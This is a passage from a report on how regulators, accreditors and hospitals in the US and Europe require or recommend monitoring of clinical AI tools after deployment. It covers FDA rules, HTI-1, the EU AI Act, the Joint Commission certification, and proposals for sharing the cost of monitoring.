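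ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents, so they do not measure how often AI makes mistakes. The share who were unsure may be the most useful result, because many of these people are responsible for knowing about such errors.

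On November 18, 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in Las Vegas that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build it and aims to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker did not disclose the contract's value, timetable or any participating hospitals. He also said the expanded reporting network had begun to receive AI reports, but the article gives no number. The FDA has separately asked for advice on measuring the performance of AI devices in practice but does not appear to have publicly confirmed the contract.

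The contract could eventually provide information that the reporting network cannot. If participating hospitals recorded every use of a device and checked a random sample of its results, ECRI could estimate an error rate without relying on anyone to file a report. ECRI has not said whether the framework will require either step.

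## What regulators and accreditors require

No federal rule in the United States appears to require hospitals to check regularly whether their AI tools still work. The closest rules cover only some tools, apply to someone other than the hospital, or require less than monitoring. Conteh and colleagues describe how oversight is divided among federal agencies, none of which oversees a tool from development to retirement. The FDA reviews devices before sale, ASTP certifies health record software, the agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through its payment rules, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims.

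These are the main legal duties that bear on a tool already in use:

| Rule | Who must act | Tools covered | Relevant duty | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting (21 CFR Part 803) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Medical devices | Report certain harms after they happen | Long established | Civil fines |
| Health-IT transparency rule (HTI-1) | Vendors of certified record software | Predictive tools they supply | Disclose how they test and maintain the tool | January 2025 | Loss of certification |
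| Non-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Hospitals that receive federal health funds | Tools that support decisions about patients | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | May 2025 | Corrective action, or ultimately loss of funds |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | AI that helps decide whether care is necessary | Periodically review performance and outcomes | January 2025 | State penalties |
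| Texas SB 1188 | Clinicians | AI for diagnosis | Review the records it creates | September 2025 | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Includes many medical devices | Monitor, keep logs, suspend use if there is a risk | August 2028 for medical devices | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Medical devices and the FDA

FDA rules require a hospital to report a device problem only when the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. If a sepsis alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the hospital would not have to report the drop unless staff linked the alert to a particular death or serious injury.

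Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. In 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance, which advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal analysis). FDA guidance is not binding, so a company could legally disregard that advice.

Some manufacturers have a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make specified updates to a device without applying to the FDA again. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. The plans let a manufacturer quickly repair a model whose performance is declining. But notice from the vendor becomes more important, because a hospital's tool can change without a new FDA decision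 to signal the change.

Many hospital tools are outside the FDA's authority because the 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for administrative support, some kinds of clinical decision support and several record-system functions. The FDA can also clear a device without proof that it improves patients' health. Both points come from *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), which reports the discussions of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA.

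In 2025 the FDA requested comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a response when performance changes. In 2026 it asked about generative AI devices, and the American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). These requests created no duties for anyone, and neither does the contract ECRI says it has with the FDA.

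### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues repeat the claim that only 9% of AI tools had a surveillance plan. The claim comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, October 2024), which covers the public approval documents of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023.

The review found that 9.0% of the devices' documents, or about 62, contained a prospective study for surveillance after launch. This is a narrower measure than having a surveillance plan, because a plan could rely on other sources, such as complaints and software logs. A manufacturer could also have a study that the public document leaves out.

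Such omissions are common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined almost the same set of devices and found that many of the FDA's summaries lacked basic information, such as the design of the study behind the clearance. The 9% therefore measures what public documents disclosed up to 2023, and the share of manufacturers with some kind of plan was probably higher. The figure also covers only manufacturers, so it is not comparable with the 58% of hospitals that reported monitoring most of their predictive models.

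### Transparency, discrimination and state law

The health-IT transparency rule, HTI-1, came closest to giving hospitals the information they need for monitoring. It applies to vendors seeking federal certification for their record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so few large vendors can do without it. Vendors had to tell users how they tested each predictive tool they supplied, how often they checked that it remained valid, and when they planned to update it.

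In December 2025 ASTP proposed removing these disclosures, which it calls model cards, as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information in its contract. Federal health-IT rules were still under revision in 2026, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on it.

The non-discrimination rule, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals themselves. Since May 1, 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty continues for as long as the hospital uses the tool, but the rule sets no schedule or method for checking. The rule covers only discrimination, so a deterioration alert that became equally bad for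 all patients would not breach it.

State laws fill few of these gaps. Conteh and colleagues say they focus on patients' rights, privacy and transparency. California's SB 1120 requires periodic review of an AI tool's performance and outcomes, but this duty falls on insurers that use AI to decide whether care is necessary. The Texas law requires clinicians to review the records that diagnostic AI creates, which may catch errors in individual patients' records, but it doesn't require anyone to count those errors.

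Hospitals can monitor a tool rigorously by withholding its alerts from a random group of patients, but this could legally count as research, which needs approval from an ethics board, or as quality improvement, which does not. Angus and colleagues report that hospitals currently classify such tests both ways, and that whoever provides the ethical oversight may lack the expertise to judge an AI deployment.

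### Duties on hospitals in Europe

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act places monitoring duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, which it calls deployers. A hospital using such a system must monitor it in line with the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system puts people's health or safety at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

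This covers much of what makes monitoring structured, including the power to stop using the AI. But the schedule and thresholds depend largely on the provider's instructions. If a manual asks users only to watch for error messages, a hospital could follow it and never calculate sensitivity. Six months of logs may also be too little, because the larger hospital in the earlier example needed a year of cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

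These duties have not yet begun. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes would probably fall into neither group.

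In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the EU's AI Act where most of the Act's requirements, including those for hospitals, would not apply directly. Manufacturers must already monitor their devices after launch under the EU's medical device law, so the proposal would mainly affect what hospitals must do.

In England, a more modest duty already applies under a safety standard called DCB0160. It requires National Health Service (NHS) organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and review safety concerns and incidents after launch. The standard itself sets no fine. NHS England's 2025 guidance applies it to ambient scribes, whether or not they count as medical devices. But the standard relies on people to foresee or report hazards, so a slow loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

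### The Joint Commission's guidance

In the United States, private organisations have described hospital monitoring in more detail than regulators have. The Joint Commission, a non-profit that inspects and accredits hospitals, released guidance on September 17, 2025, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. It issued the guidance jointly with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI.

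Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers clinical, administrative and operational tools, including those outside the FDA's authority. It recommends that hospitals have a written policy naming who monitors their tools and how. The policy should provide for:

- regular tests of performance and reliability
- comparison of outputs with known values
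- checks on outcomes relevant to the tool's use
- up-to-date input data
- a dashboard
- a way to report errors to leaders and vendors

Under this scheme, monitoring begins before purchase. Hospitals should ask how the vendor tested the tool and whether the vendor will validate or adjust it on a sample that resembles their own patients. They should also settle who will do the monitoring during contract negotiations. After launch, the vendor should have a way to tell the people responsible for the tool about updates, so that they can run unscheduled checks in response.

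Under the guidance, hospitals should use their existing quality and safety committees where they can, and match the effort to the risk. Tools that influence clinical decisions need frequent checks, while those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" need only periodic ones. This is a sensible use of scarce staff time, but it suits ambient scribes badly. A scribe is a documentation tool, yet at UC Davis about one draft in 20 contained an error that doctors judged a serious risk. A hospital that sorted its tools by this wording alone could easily give its scribe only periodic checks when it needs frequent ones.

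The guidance's monitoring section doesn't set a minimum frequency for monitoring, define a limit that should trigger action, or require that someone be able to pause a tool. A hospital would have to add all three to its own plan. The guidance is advisory, and its publishers describe it as an initial, high-level document.

### The voluntary certification

The Joint Commission launched a certification based on this work in June 2026. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff education and transparency, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It certifies organisations, not AI products. Applicants do not need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation.

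The certification requires more monitoring than the guidance in one respect. Ken Grubbs, who oversees the Joint Commission's accreditation and certification work, told Healthcare Dive that organisations need some type of registry of the products they use, must track changes to those products, and need the kind of monitoring that any quality or safety programme would have.

The Joint Commission deliberately left the details to each applicant. It considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but dropped the idea because small hospitals did not have enough people to fill the positions. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, said in the same interview that the chief operating officer at a small hospital may also be "the same person who's fixing the boiler". Applicants also decide which products need governance. This makes the certificate attainable for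 small hospitals, but two certified hospitals may monitor the same sepsis alert very differently.

Assessors ask for evidence, so a written policy alone is not enough. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, announced in July 2026 that it was the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the assessor's visit in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used "tracers", a method familiar from hospital inspections. This meant choosing a tool from the inventory and following it from purchase to bedside.

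For the chosen tool, the assessor asked to see the vendor contract, the health system's evaluation data, and how the system had introduced the tool and classified its risk. The assessor then asked staff whether they knew the tool existed, and whether they followed it slavishly or ignored it. One emergency nurse said its output was, like a white blood cell count, one more piece of information to consider.

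A tracer is a good test of whether staff on the ward follow a policy, which an executive's survey answer cannot show. But an assessor cannot choose a tool that is missing from the inventory, and such tools are the most likely to go unmonitored. A hospital could also produce impressive records of how it selected and launched a tool but have few from the following year. Klein's account mentions evaluation data but does not say whether the assessor asked for monthly results or for an example of a problem that monitoring had found.

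It is too early to judge uptake. The Joint Commission (2025) evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes, but it does not appear to have said how many AI certificates it has issued, and Hackensack Meridian is the only recipient that has attracted much notice. Klein said that Hackensack Meridian had governed its AI for years before the programme existed. If later applicants are similar, the certificate will mostly go to hospitals that already monitor their tools.

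Most American hospitals use accreditation, usually from the Joint Commission, to show that they meet the conditions for participating in Medicare. Hospitals currently lose nothing by ignoring the Joint Commission's AI certificate, but they would find it very hard to refuse AI monitoring if it became part of accreditation.

Other accreditors are starting similar programmes. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that URAC, which accredits many kinds of healthcare organisation, gave its first AI accreditations to the companies Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced a programme that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).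 A programme for one specialty could set much more specific tests, since every applicant uses similar tools and can compare their output with radiologists' reports.

### Who should do the monitoring?

Hospitals, researchers and policy specialists disagree about who should bear the main responsibility. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* (2025) supports voluntary pre- and post-deployment standards that hospitals and others would help write. The Stanford brief by Fang and colleagues suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring. Angus and colleagues want a federally supported national data network that can evaluate tools across many kinds of hospital.

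These sources all have an interest or a viewpoint to keep in mind. The AHA represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations that would bear the cost of a mandatory rule. Fang and colleagues developed their own monitoring method. The JAMA paper's many authors include employees of Epic, Google, Microsoft, CHAI and the Joint Commission. The paper welcomes the certification that CHAI and the Joint Commission were then developing.

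#### Cost

Voluntary standards cost the government almost nothing and leave each hospital to pay for its own monitoring or go without. Hospitals that do monitor repeat much of each other's work. Stanford's team estimated that a repeat audit would take 75 hours. If the 95 organisations that used Epic's second sepsis model in 2025 each ran one such audit a year, the audits would take about 7,100 hours in total, or the time of three or four full-time staff. A vendor that did the work once for everyone would probably pass the cost on in its prices, but the total cost should be lower.

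A national network would be the most expensive to start. Angus and colleagues call the $35 billion that the federal government spent to encourage EHR adoption relatively modest, because more than 97% of health systems adopted EHRs within a decade. They do not estimate the cost of an AI network, but they warn that comprehensive evaluation and monitoring with today's methods would probably be prohibitively expensive. That expense is an argument for shared systems, but also a reason to expect delay.

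#### Access to data

The AHA rightly complains that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes it harder for hospitals to find their flaws. But a voluntary standard gives a hospital no right to see a vendor's logs or to be told about updates. Fang and colleagues similarly note that nearly all methods for estimating an imaging model's confidence as it runs need access to its internal workings, which commercial vendors rarely give.

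Vendors lack the outcome data, which is in the hospital's records. A vendor that checks its own product also has a reason to choose flattering measures. Epic's first sepsis model looked much better with Epic's definition of sepsis than with Michigan's. A law requiring vendors to monitor their products would therefore need independent definitions of the outcomes, and hospitals would still have to supply the data.

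The network that Angus and colleagues propose could combine both kinds of information. It would analyse patient records at each hospital without moving them, much as the FDA's Sentinel system does to monitor drug safety. But prescription records are fairly standard, while studying an alert requires data on which version ran, who saw it and what they did. Some of this data is commercially sensitive, and Angus and colleagues expect frequent updates to be very challenging.

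#### Small hospitals

Small and independent hospitals would gain least from voluntary standards, because standards don't provide the analysts needed to apply them. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner quoted by Angus and colleagues, did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Michigan and Stanford have both tested deployed models in detail, so his claim is too broad, but it is close to the truth for a 25-bed hospital.

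A duty on vendors would help small hospitals soonest. A national network would help them more in the long run by pooling their few cases, provided that it included them. Angus and colleagues observe that the institutions best able to assess AI may not represent other settings well. Small hospitals would need money to take part in the network.

The three proposals could work together, because each party has something the others lack. The easiest first step is a legal duty on vendors to announce changes and give hospitals their logs. This would help every later arrangement and need not wait for a national network. Hospitals would still have to provide outcome data and decide when to switch a tool off, while a shared service could do the statistics.

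The FDA could impose such a duty only on medical devices, which would leave out most ambient scribes and many of the tools in hospital record systems. Covering those would require a new law, or Medicare or large groups of hospitals would have to make the duty a condition of paying for software.

None of this would establish whether the tools make patients healthier. Angus and colleagues found that proposed monitoring standards cover safety and compliance with procedures. The tacit assumption is that the tools were proved effective before launch or that no proof is needed.
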